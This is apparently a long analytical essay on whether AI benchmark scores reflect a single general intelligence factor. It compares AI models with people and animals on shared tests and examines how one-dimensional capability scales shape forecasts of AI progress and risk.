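Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is illusory and mostly a stand-in for model size. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 kinds of problem, from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Kearns then added model size to the analysis and assumed that scores rise along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. This analysis found two large factors, accounting for 41% and 36% of the shared variance, and a third with 14%.

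But the curve seems to have caused the split. When Kearns used it without including size, the three main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before. In a more direct test, subtracting from each score what the model's size predicted lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the positive manifold, but the remaining correlations are still about as strong as those in human tests.

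It is also unclear why a link with size should make a factor illusory. Model size explained 47% of the variance in Kearns's dominant factor. Neocortex volume explained a similar share of the variance in primate species' general scores before correction for ancestry, and primatologists took this as support for the score. If larger models are better at everything because of their size, then size is a cause of general ability rather than an alternative explanation. Forecasters still need to know about the link, because progress on such a factor may slow if models stop growing.

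Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible factor structures, using more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard as Kearns but all six of its benchmarks. They preferred a general factor combined with a separate factor for each benchmark. Given one correct and one incorrect answer from data not used to fit it, this structure rated the correct answer as more likely to be correct 95% of the time. A single general factor did so 90% of the time, so it provided most of the accuracy by itself. A structure with six unrelated abilities, one for each benchmark, also reached 95%, but it could not explain why the benchmarks correlate.

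Scores on the general factor rose reliably with model size, even after Hardy and colleagues controlled for who had submitted each model and how it had been trained. Most benchmark-specific factors barely rose with size, although one for knowledge did. Training models to follow instructions greatly improved scores on the factor specific to an instruction-following benchmark, but was associated with lower scores on the factor specific to a benchmark of reasoning about stories.

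Ranking models by the general factor gave an order similar to the leaderboard's, with a correlation of 0.86, but only one of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%. A general factor can therefore separate strong models from weak ones and still be a poor guide to which of two leading models is better.

### A creativity factor

In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) looked for a general factor in creativity. They combined 67 tests into scores for six domains: brainstorming, problem solving, science and engineering, stories, figurative language and humour. Across 83 models, one component explained 81.5% of the variance in these scores, compared with the 17% expected if the scores were unrelated.

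They then asked whether this creativity factor was just general intelligence. They measured reasoning with puzzles such as completing a pattern of letters in a scrambled alphabet, which a model can't easily solve from memory. The creativity score correlated at 0.55 with these puzzles and at 0.62 with a test of knowledge. After they removed the variation that puzzle scores predicted, the six domains still formed a single factor. Judging by the reported reliabilities, the average correlation between domains fell from about 0.8 to 0.63.

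This control is too weak to establish a separate creative ability. One reasoning task measures general ability imperfectly, so controlling for it leaves much of that ability's influence in place. What remains could reflect creativity or the same general factor that other benchmarks measure. A stricter test would control for reasoning, knowledge and model size together.

Another experiment gives better evidence that the tests respond to something specific. Telling 18 models to be creative instead of effective raised their scores on a smaller set of tasks by 1.4 standard deviations of the change, while switching on extended reasoning in ten models raised them by 0.34. These results are evidence about what earns a high score on the tasks, but they don't explain why some models do better than others across all six domains.

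Beaty and colleagues also gave five creative tasks to people and models, and found that performance was more general across tasks in the models than in people. The models' shared history might explain that difference, but a narrower choice of tests can't, since both groups did the same tasks.

### Shared history

Laboratory mice may be related, but AI developers often make a new model by copying an old one and retraining it. Hardy and colleagues note that many leaderboard entries are retrained, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. A copy inherits the original's strengths and weaknesses, so a hundred copies provide much less evidence than a hundred separately built models. Even separately built models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and Krakauer adds that developers design them to do well on known benchmarks.

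Models also improve over time, which can create a general factor from unrelated skills. Suppose four models come out in 2023 and take tests of chess and Latin translation. They score 20 and 20, 20 and 40, 40 and 20, and 40 and 40, so the two skills are uncorrelated. Four new models come out in 2024 with the same pattern but 20 points higher on everything, and four more in 2025 score another 20 points higher. Among models of any one year, a chess score says nothing about Latin. Across all twelve models, the variance between years is 267 and the variance within years is 100, so the correlation is

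267/(267 + 100) = 0.73.

That happens to equal the average correlation in Ilić and Gignac's data. With ten such skills, the first component would explain 75% of the variance, even though being good at one skill didn't help any model with another.

The result also depends on which years a researcher includes. Without the 2023 models, the correlation falls to 0.5. Epoch AI likewise warns that, in its own data, benchmarks that span many years correlate more strongly because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

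Krakauer tested how much of the real factor comes from release date. Date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each of the five benchmarks. Subtracting the trend over time lowered the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. Release date therefore explains some of the factor, but most of it remains. Date can't explain much of Ilić and Gignac's result, since half of their models appeared on the leaderboard within about three months of one another. But their models differed greatly in size, which can have the same effect as date.

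Other shared causes are harder to remove. A laboratory with more money can buy better data for mathematics, programming and translation, which will make its models better at all three even if the work on each is separate. Epoch AI contrasts this "contingent" explanation with a "deep" one, in which a single underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks. Both explanations predict much the same benchmark scores. Claudiness slightly favours the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's work on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

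An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations better than another factor analysis. Researchers could train a model on one ability and test whether unrelated abilities improve, much as Matzel's team did when it trained working memory in mice. They would have to make sure the training data contained nothing like the other tests, which is difficult when a model has already been trained on much of the internet.

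For now, the AI factor resembles G more than g. The models in these samples differ in generation, size and maker, much as species differ in ancestry and brain size. A benchmark score also has little noise, like a species average, because it averages over many questions. A closer equivalent of g would come from training many copies of one model on the same data from different random starting points, then testing whether the copies that did better on one benchmark also did better on the others. None of these analyses has done this.

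### What a forecaster needs from the trend

A forecaster may reasonably reply that none of this matters for predicting how capable the best models will be in two years, because the corrections remove the trend that the forecast depends on. If chess and Latin scores have both risen by 20 points a year, the best guess is that both will rise by another 20 next year, whether one ability drives both gains or two separate teams do.

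Epoch AI's index has had some success of this kind. Ho and colleagues estimate that the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A straight line fitted to models released before September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, because reasoning models then arrived. Krakauer thinks these models broke up the general factor, but even if they did, a single number would still have forecast progress fairly well.

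The index also accounts for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Individual benchmarks accounted for a median of 62%. Both the index and task length have risen over time, so their correlation is weak evidence of a single ability, as with chess and Latin in the example. The correlation is still useful for forecasting, as long as whatever has raised both continues.

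How long this trend lasts depends on its cause. If a single ability drives the scores, a better model should also improve at tasks that no laboratory has trained it for. If laboratories have to pay to improve each ability separately, the trend will continue only for the abilities they keep funding.

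## Humans, animals and AI systems given the same tests

The general factors in AI benchmark scores were derived only from AI models, so a person or a chimpanzee has no position on them. To place different kinds of mind on one scale, researchers must give them all the same tasks, and those tasks must measure the same ability in each.

### A shared scale needs a shared order of difficulty

Item response theory is a method for placing test questions and the subjects who answer them on one scale. Each question, or item, has a difficulty b, and each subject has an ability θ. In the simplest version, the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty:

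P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the S-shaped curve from Ho and colleagues' index. This version omits the extra slopes.

The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% with one more unit of ability and 27% with one less.

Ability and difficulty scores have meaning only relative to one another, because adding 1 to all of them leaves every prediction unchanged. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, warn that abilities estimated in one population are not properly comparable with those estimated in another, even if both took the same tests. Shared items can put two populations on one scale only if both find the same items hard.

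The formula can be rearranged so that the log odds of success, ln(P/(1 − P)), equal the subject's ability minus the item's difficulty, θ − b. The difference between one subject's log odds on two items therefore depends only on the items' difficulties, because the subject's ability cancels out. Under this model, the same item must be harder for every subject, and by the same amount.

People and AI models can find different versions of the same test harder. Haznitrama and colleagues used Raven's matrices, in which a subject works out the pattern in a three-by-three grid and picks the missing cell from eight options. The cells contain pictures in one version and strings of characters in the other. People solved 81% of the picture puzzles and 43% of the text puzzles, while GPT-5 solved about 28% of the picture puzzles and 54% of the text puzzles.

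If we treat the text and picture versions of the puzzles as one item each, text is 1.8 log-odds units harder than pictures for people but 1.1 units easier for GPT-5, so no single pair of difficulties fits both. GPT-5's estimated ability is 0.4 units above people's on the text version and 2.4 units below on the picture version. The winner of a mixed test would therefore depend on the mixture, with GPT-5 ahead if more than 83% of the puzzles were in text.

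Giving each item its own slope, as Ho and colleagues do, allows one item to be harder than another for a weak subject and easier for a strong one. But as long as more ability always helps, the abler subject must still do better on both items. GPT-5's lead over people on the text puzzles doesn't settle whether a single ability scale fits, because only nine people took the text version. xAI's Grok 4 Fast is a clearer case against a single scale. It solved 69% of the text puzzles and about 10% of the picture puzzles, which is no better than guessing. A single ability score can't place it above people on text and below them on pictures.

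The comparison is rough because the human score on pictures comes from an earlier study with different participants, and the text puzzles are not translations of the pictures. Still, a reversal this large means that the test does not relate to ability in the same way in both groups, which is a failure of measurement invariance. Separate abilities for text and pictures would fit the scores, but would mean giving up a single scale.

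### Neuropsychological tests for language models

The matrices come from a 2026 battery that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted from tests psychologists use on people and gave to ten models. The second test measures spatial working memory. The subject opens several boxes one at a time to find a token hidden in one of them. Each time the subject finds the token, it moves to a box that has not yet held it. The score is the share of tokens found, reduced for avoidable errors such as reopening a box already known to be empty.

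Language models can use earlier turns only if the prompt repeats them, so the researchers gave the models a full record of past moves. Eleven people took the test both with and without that record. The table shows scores on the hard version, which had 12 boxes and two kinds of token, when both the people and the models had the record.

| Subject | Text | Pictures only |
|---|---|---|
| People (average of 11) | 0.97 | 0.96 |
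| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.76 | 0.14 |

Changing the format hardly affects people's performance, but some models go from near-perfect to very poor. The pictures also made models' scores inconsistent. On the easy version, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the measured gap between their performance with pictures and with the other format may be out of date.

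In the third test, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a subject matches cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which rule applies. The only feedback is "correct" or "incorrect", and after five correct matches in a row the rule changes without warning. People averaged 0.84 with a record of past moves and 0.78 without one. More models reached the human range on this test than on the other two.

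The human groups consisted of nine and eleven young adults. They serve as reference points but not as norms, which require a large sample that represents the population. If a model scores higher than either group, its percentile in the human population is still unknown.

Haznitrama and colleagues also compared which test versions were hard for people and for models. Across ten versions of the box and card tests, two people's orders of difficulty typically correlated at 0.79. GPT-5's order correlated with the human one at 0.72 and Gemini 3 Pro's at 0.79, while the other eight models had correlations near or below zero. This gives some support to a shared scale, because two of the strongest models came closest to the human order. But the comparison covers only ten versions of two tests, and GPT-5 reversed the human order on the matrices.

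The team found the general factor among 156 models using standard benchmarks, not this battery. It explained 75% of the variance, with loadings from 0.77 to 0.94. Among the ten models tested on the battery, average battery scores correlated with average benchmark scores at 0.86, but scores on the picture matrices correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. A general factor calculated from the usual benchmarks would therefore fail to capture one of the largest differences between these models and people.

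### How much an agent can do, and how evenly

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed measuring generality for one agent at a time. They start with a measure of task difficulty, h, and plot the agent's success rate ψ(h) at each difficulty. Capability is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ψ(h)dh.

The second measure, spread, captures how far the curve departs from a clean step, with complete success up to some difficulty and complete failure beyond it:

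S = √(2∫hψ(h)dh − Ψ²).

Generality is 1/S. Three imaginary agents, facing tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10, show how the two measures come apart.

| Tasks solved | Capability | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| All up to difficulty 5, none above | 5 | 0 |
| Half at every difficulty | 5 | 5 |
| None up to difficulty 5, all above | 5 | 7.1 |

On a test with equally many tasks at each difficulty, all three agents would get the same total. The first does equally well on equally difficult tasks. The second might solve every task about numbers and none about words, which would make it a specialist despite having the same total. On a normalised measure of generality, the three agents score 1, 0 and −1.

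Psychometric g can't make this distinction because it describes a population. A group with a strong g may still contain a few extreme specialists, and g doesn't identify them. The value of g also changes with the sample. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that anyone can copy an AI system many times, and enough copies of one unusual specialist would make all the other agents look unusual. The first agent in the table keeps its capability of 5 and spread of 0 whoever else takes the test, as long as the difficulties don't come from the other agents' scores.

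Perfect generality would also solve the problem of weights. If two agents each solve everything up to some difficulty and nothing above it, the more capable one solves every task that the other solves. It then ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. But both agents have to be perfectly general on the same measure of difficulty, and the agents that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested mostly were not:

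- Completing letter series: 48 people had an average normalised generality of 0.45. Two simple programs that look for arithmetic progressions reached high capability but were less general than most people, because they solved some hard series and failed easy ones of another kind.
- Recognising distorted images: people had the highest capability and generality, ahead of macaques and six artificial neural networks. People and macaques always scored above 60% on the easiest images, and none of the networks did.
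- Remembering odours: ten rats had to pick out a new smell after up to 71 earlier ones. Their generality was only 0.28, because success depended little on how many odours they had to remember.
- The Primate Cognition Test Battery: children, chimpanzees and orangutans averaged 0.91.

The last figure looks impressive partly because of the method. The researchers had no independent measure of difficulty for these tasks, so they turned each score into a series of thresholds. An animal that passes a high threshold necessarily passes the lower ones on the same task, which makes its results look orderly.

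Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that people tended to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of 2021. There were exceptions, including one benchmark of simple learning problems in which machines were about as capable as people and more general.

The metric's main weakness is that its results depend on how difficulty is measured. Among 419 programs for classifying iris flowers, the correlation between capability and generality was −0.32 under one reasonable measure of difficulty and 0.11 under another, although the programs and their answers were the same. If difficulty is defined by what people find hard, a machine that finds different things hard will look erratic, even if its pattern of performance is just as orderly. The metric is independent of any population only when difficulty is defined by the task itself, such as by the number of odours to remember.

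### Animal experiments in a virtual arena

The Animal-AI Environment is a simulated laboratory in which a person or a program controls a small agent in a walled arena. Green and yellow spheres represent food, red zones end the trial in failure, and the agent loses points over time, which creates a pressure similar to hunger. Beyret and colleagues introduced it in *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), partly because they hoped to separate abilities that occur together in animals but may not in AI.

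Its test set has 300 tasks in three variants each, almost all adapted from animal research. They include detours around transparent barriers, like the cylinder task, and versions of the trap-tube and string-pulling problems. To test object permanence, for example, the program freezes the agent while a green sphere drops behind a wall, then releases the agent to test whether it looks there. In a 2019 competition, developers knew which objects would appear but not what the tasks were.

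*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 agents from the competition on 40 of the tasks. On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the agents earned 34%. The two groups did about equally well at reaching visible food and at choosing the better of two rewards. The children were significantly better at everything else, including detours and hidden objects, although both groups did poorly on tasks that required tools.

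The ten levels of the test set are roughly in order of difficulty. The children's scores fell steadily from level to level, with a rank correlation of −0.82, while the agents' scores fell less regularly (−0.38, which could be chance). Ten levels are too few to prove that the patterns differ. Still, the agents did especially badly on the third level, which involves static obstacles, and recovered on the next two, which a single ability score would not show.

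In a 2025 paper also called *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues tested Dreamer-v3, an algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings and had set records in Minecraft. Although its training included one variant of every task, it would have placed only 25th in the 2019 competition, two places ahead of an agent that followed simple handwritten rules.

The latest comparison with children tested language models. Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, gave the same 40 tasks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model received an image of the arena and replied with commands such as "go forward 10" or "turn 90 degrees". The models could complete some tasks without special training, but children outperformed them. These were leading models two years ago, so the result does not measure the current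 gap.

### Profiles instead of ranks

If no single ability score fits both people and machines, researchers can compare each mind with what a task requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ADeLe, which has 18 scales for doing this. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how much work a question involves and how unusual it is, since a model may have memorised a familiar one.

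A written guide defines each level from 0 (not needed) to 5 and above. On most knowledge scales, level 1 corresponds to elementary school, 3 to high school and 5 to graduate study. A language model applied the guide to 16,108 benchmark questions. The amount of work needs its own scale because length alone can make a test hard. Someone who gets 95% of simple sums right will get ten in a row right only 60% of the time, even though the individual sums are no harder.

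The same scales measure both tasks and models. A model's level on a scale is roughly the demand at which it succeeds half the time on tasks that demand no more than that on any other scale. Suppose a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the model's level is 2. Averages would hide this, because the model's average level is 2.25 and the task's average demand is only 1.25.

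Zhou and colleagues tested whether these ratings predict success. When a model had answered only one of two questions correctly, their method identified which one 73% to 85% of the time on kinds of task it had not seen before, according to the ADeLe Team. The profiles also differed in ways that a single number would not show. Knowledge depended mostly on model size, while training models to reason at length improved logic and, more surprisingly, understanding of other minds.

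*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* places people on the same scales as AI models. It uses 183 questions from TIMSS, an international school test in mathematics and science, for which the success rates of 13- and 14-year-olds are known. The analysis covers 21 models and sorts the scales into ten groups. In the seven groups where a comparison was possible, models overtook a student in roughly the top fifth between mid-2023 and mid-2024. The best models have since exceeded level 5 in every group.

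However, that student is imaginary, someone who correctly answers every question that at least 20% of students can answer and fails all the rest. Real students don't have this perfect generality on the human order of difficulty. The comparison is also of little use for judging the strongest models, because its questions stop at level 5 and it doesn't include Claude models. In a follow-up project, Romero and colleagues try to tie the scales to the whole world population, but *Tracking AI progress* describes that extrapolation as too fragile to use for now.

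The ADeLe Team argues that fixed scales are better than a factor or Epoch AI's index, because adding new models does not change the old models' scores. That is an advantage, but people still chose ADeLe's 18 scales. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a different set in 2025, in which experts assign the levels directly. The ADeLe Team found that the initial choice matters little as long as researchers check which scales predict performance. The present version of ADeLe covers only text, so it can't yet represent the gap between text and pictures in the neuropsychological tests.

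### What a pass or a failure means

A machine may pass a human test without the ability people need to pass it. In people, the box test mainly tests memory. All the participants in Haznitrama's study blamed their errors on forgetting which boxes they had opened, and the record of past moves raised their average from 0.90 to 0.98. A language model with that record doesn't have to remember anything, so its score measures how well it uses the information in front of it. Card sorting has a similar problem. Patients with schizophrenia tend to do worse on it, which helps researchers interpret a person's score but not a language model's.

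Changing details that should not matter is a good way to detect shortcuts. Voudouris and colleagues compared a simple food-finding task with a version that had oddly coloured walls and floor. The AI agents did much worse in the coloured arena. Moving the starting point and the reward also changed their scores. The agents had evidently learned something narrower than how to reach food. Animal researchers have long used such controls, which work on both animals and machines because they don't require any assumption about what happens inside the subject.

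The opposite mistake is to count every failure as a missing ability. Voudouris and colleagues use the term "anthropofabulation" for exaggerating what humans can do and then holding other minds to that standard. For example, children don't reliably bend a wire into a hook without instruction until they are eight to ten, although the task looks easy. Testing children in the virtual arena guarded against this error, and each of the 40 tasks was solved by at least six of them.

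A test format designed for humans can also hinder a machine. The language models in the arena saw nothing while they were moving, whereas children watched the screen continuously. In the picture version of the hard box test, more than half of Claude Sonnet 4's guesses named boxes that did not exist, so most of its errors came from misreading the grid. GPT-5 scored 0.63 on that version and 0.99 when the researchers added text that gave the same information about the boxes in a form it could read.

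## Forecasting AI risk with one capability axis

Forecasters put animals, people and machines on one capability axis long before anyone gave all three the same tests. Some of their forecasts assume only that minds can be ranked. Others assume that the distances between minds are meaningful, or that a single cause underlies all their abilities, and these assumptions are much harder to defend.

### Ordered minds

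The best-known ordering comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote and criticise in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Bostrom put the AI systems of the time far below a human baseline. Later systems would match one person, then match humanity's combined intellectual ability, and finally far exceed it.

A rough order is enough for that sequence, but Bostrom also asked how fast AI would become more intelligent. He treated the growth rate of intelligence as the effort that goes into improving a system divided by how hard the system is to improve. A growth rate requires units as well as an order. If one measure of intelligence grows exponentially, its logarithm grows at a steady rate, even though both measures rank every mind identically. The same history can therefore be an explosion on one measure and steady progress on the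 other. Chilson and Schwitzgebel correctly point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless minds have a linear order, but that order isn't sufficient without units.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, drew a stronger conclusion from chimpanzees. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, although ours are more than three times as large, and the two lineages separated only six or seven million years ago. Yet only humans have been to the Moon. Yudkowsky reasoned that if such a small difference in design had such a large effect, the range from the least to the most gifted person must be a narrow band on the scale of possible minds. The essay *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* restates this argument and presents it as a serious possibility that AI will jump from below that band to far above it before anyone realises.

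This argument requires distances on two scales, one for design and one for effects, and a rule that connects them. The rule rests on one case, the difference between apes and humans, and research on apes suggests another reading of it. Macphail attributed human superiority to a device for acquiring language, and the children in Herrmann's study outperformed the chimpanzees mainly in social skills. If language let people accumulate knowledge over generations, the small change in design mattered because it added a particular ability, not because it moved the brain slightly further along a general axis. The effect was also slow, since people with modern brains lived for more than 100,000 years before anyone built a city. AI systems start with the knowledge people have accumulated, so they can skip that wait, but they also can't get the same jump from it again.

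In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy, and when someone could afford it. One anchor was the computation a human brain performs in the first 10⁹ seconds of life, or about 30 years. Cotra took the brain to perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which makes 10²⁴ operations over that time. Another anchor was the computation performed by all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. If together they perform 10²⁵ operations a second, and the first neurons appeared 10¹⁶ seconds ago, the total is about 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra spread the probability over these two figures and several in between. The median date was around 2050, and in 2022 Cotra moved it to around 2040.

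The method assumes that more computation means more ability, in both animals and machines. Among animals, this holds only loosely. Jackdaws, whose brains are less than a ninetieth the size of gorillas' brains, scored higher than gorillas on the cylinder task. But if the computation that developers can afford grows fourfold a year, a ninetyfold error moves the forecast date by little more than three years. The gap of 17 orders of magnitude between the two anchors mattered far more to the forecast.

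Cotra now works at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and no longer needs comparisons with animals to make a forecast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (November 2026), Cotra extrapolated from measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

### Task length

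METR's best-known measure uses people's working time as the scale of difficulty. Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to AI models. For each model they then fit the familiar S-shaped curve:

P = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here t is how long the task takes a person, β is the slope of the curve, and h is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. METR calls h the model's time horizon. A horizon of two hours means that the model has an even chance on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not that the model works for two hours.

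Measuring difficulty by human working time solves a problem with the capability indexes, which estimate difficulty from other models' scores, so their estimates can change as new models come out. It also makes distances on the scale concrete, because a doubled horizon corresponds to tasks that take people twice as long. The measure can work without a single cause behind the scores, but tasks that take people longer must also be harder for models, by about the same amount for every kind of task.

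Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that models' time horizons are about 20 times longer on easy-to-check software tasks than on METR's tasks. The author had expected a factor of about four, and thinks more than 100 is plausible. On tasks drawn at random from the work of AI companies, the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's. The same models' horizons therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60 between these two kinds of software work.

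That factor equals between five and six doublings. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used doubling times of 4 to 4.5 months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). If the horizon for every kind of task grew at that rate, a forecaster could move a predicted date by about two years just by choosing different tasks.

Predicting a date also requires a threshold. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wanted to forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they admit that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about whether time horizons will keep doubling faster. Lifland and colleagues now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up the engineers, which is closer to the event they want to predict.

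Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) write in their paper's title that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to measure".

### Extrapolating an index

The forecasts of November 2026 rely heavily on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

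The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

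Saying that progress has doubled requires comparing distances on the capability scale. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year. Replacing each capability score C with eᶜ fits the same benchmark results equally well, but it turns that steady progress into an acceleration, with each year's gain 1.73 times the last. A forecaster can reasonably prefer the units in which past progress was steady and measure any acceleration against that, but this is a choice about what to count as steady, and the benchmark scores don't determine it.

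Some comparisons depend only on the order of the models, so the units of the capability scale don't affect them. For example, if one laboratory reaches a given score eight months after another, the lag is still eight months when the scores are converted to different units. Extrapolations from the scores do depend on the units.

The choice of units has practical consequences. Cotra explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible reason for the increase. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. The index alone can't settle that, because its best estimate is 1.9, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9. METR had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much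 weight the index carried.

Even with the units fixed, equal gains on an index may have unequal effects. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that each further point on Epoch AI's index has recently sped up software research more than earlier points did. To predict how fast research will go, a forecaster therefore needs a second curve relating index points to research speed, and has far less data for it.

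### The objection that there is no such scale

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, rejected the idea of a single capability axis in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017). He compared Bostrom's picture to a scale of loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end and a genius at the loud end, and called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He wrote that nobody has evidence for ranking animals as different as parrots, squirrels, octopuses and gorillas by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do.

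The squirrel example rules out a ranking in which people are better than squirrels at everything, but it doesn't rule out a useful rough order, such as the one that puts apes ahead of other primates in both field reports and laboratory experiments. Kelly's argument is stronger for parrots and octopuses, since nobody has a scale that covers both.

Kelly's other main argument is that no engineering design can be the best at everything, so a general-purpose mind will always lose to specialists. This may well be right for systems of the same size and cost. But a developer who spends a thousand times more can improve every ability at once, and a system can lose to the best specialised machine in each field while still outperforming every person in all of them. The danger also doesn't have to come from one machine. Kelly grants that machines as a class outdo people at physical feats, although no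 single machine is better at all of them. A collection of specialised AI systems could likewise outdo people at mental work.

Kelly also asked AI experts for evidence that AI's output was improving exponentially and found none. METR has since provided some by tracking the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured in hours of human work.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a more careful case. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the more kinds of goals and environments it covers. To reduce this to one number, someone would have to divide all possible tasks into types, weight each type and combine the scores. One such model might put a system's intelligence at 3.56, while another, about as plausible, would give a very different figure. The same problem of choosing weights arose in ranking two animals on two tasks,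 but here the list of tasks is endless.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe AI as "strange intelligence", with strengths and weaknesses that don't go together in people. For example, a change too small for a person to see can make an image classifier mislabel a picture, which critics took as proof that it had learned nothing real. Later experiments found that the classifiers were responding consistently to features that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack intelligence. They conclude that one bizarre failure doesn't prove that a system is stupid, and that a high IQ score doesn't prove that it is broadly capable.

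Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that a single number discards a lot of information when abilities correlate weakly. They cite animal research, which they say shows poor correlations both within and between species. That is about right within species, but abilities correlate more strongly between primate species. The correlations are stronger still among AI models, so a single number loses relatively little information about them. The objection is strongest when someone puts AI models and people on the same axis, because what is hard for one can be easy for the other.

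Even if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, their view is not reassuring. They build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warns that people who expect humanlike AI before superintelligence could be caught off guard.

### Failing as a description, holding as a trend

One reply, *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, quotes a parody paper which argues that no machine could ever be larger than a human, because "large" might mean tall, heavy or voluminous. A truck is still larger than a person. The essay grants that chimpanzees are still better than people at a few mental tasks, but says that this stopped mattering at some point, and that chimpanzees now survive because people let them.

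A commenter on the essay thinks that even very capable systems will keep making mistakes that look stupid to us. They may learn to avoid situations that expose their weaknesses, as people turn on the light when they enter a dark room. The commenter thinks these weaknesses don't remove the risk to human survival, but would make events look stranger than most people imagine.

The same dispute arose over *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, which argues against putting both on one line because no human has AI's mix of strengths and weaknesses. Its author had asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could write Python and speak dozens of languages, for a text of exactly 269 words and got 401. A commenter tried the task on OpenAI's o3 model, which succeeded. Another agreed that AI abilities are uneven, but expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything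 to better at almost everything in less than five years, a period that would hardly show on a graph covering a long span of time.

A small calculation makes the disagreement more exact. Suppose AI improves at the same steady rate on three kinds of work, and draws level with people at programming in 2026, at running an office in 2028 and at repairing pipes in 2040. Its lead on each is proportional to the time since that date, so a weighted average of the three leads reaches zero at

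t = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + w₃t₃,

where the weights w add up to 1. With equal weights, AI reaches "human level" in 2031. With 80% of the weight on programming and the rest shared equally, it does so in 2027, and with 80% on pipes, in 2037. No set of weights gives a date before 2026 or after 2040.

The choice of weights is therefore arbitrary, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel object, but it can't move the date by more than the gap between the earliest and latest dates, which is five years if the commenter is right. But the list of tasks matters as much as the weights. Machines passed people at arithmetic many decades ago, and if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, AI will never pass people at some tasks, so the interval over all possible tasks may have no end.

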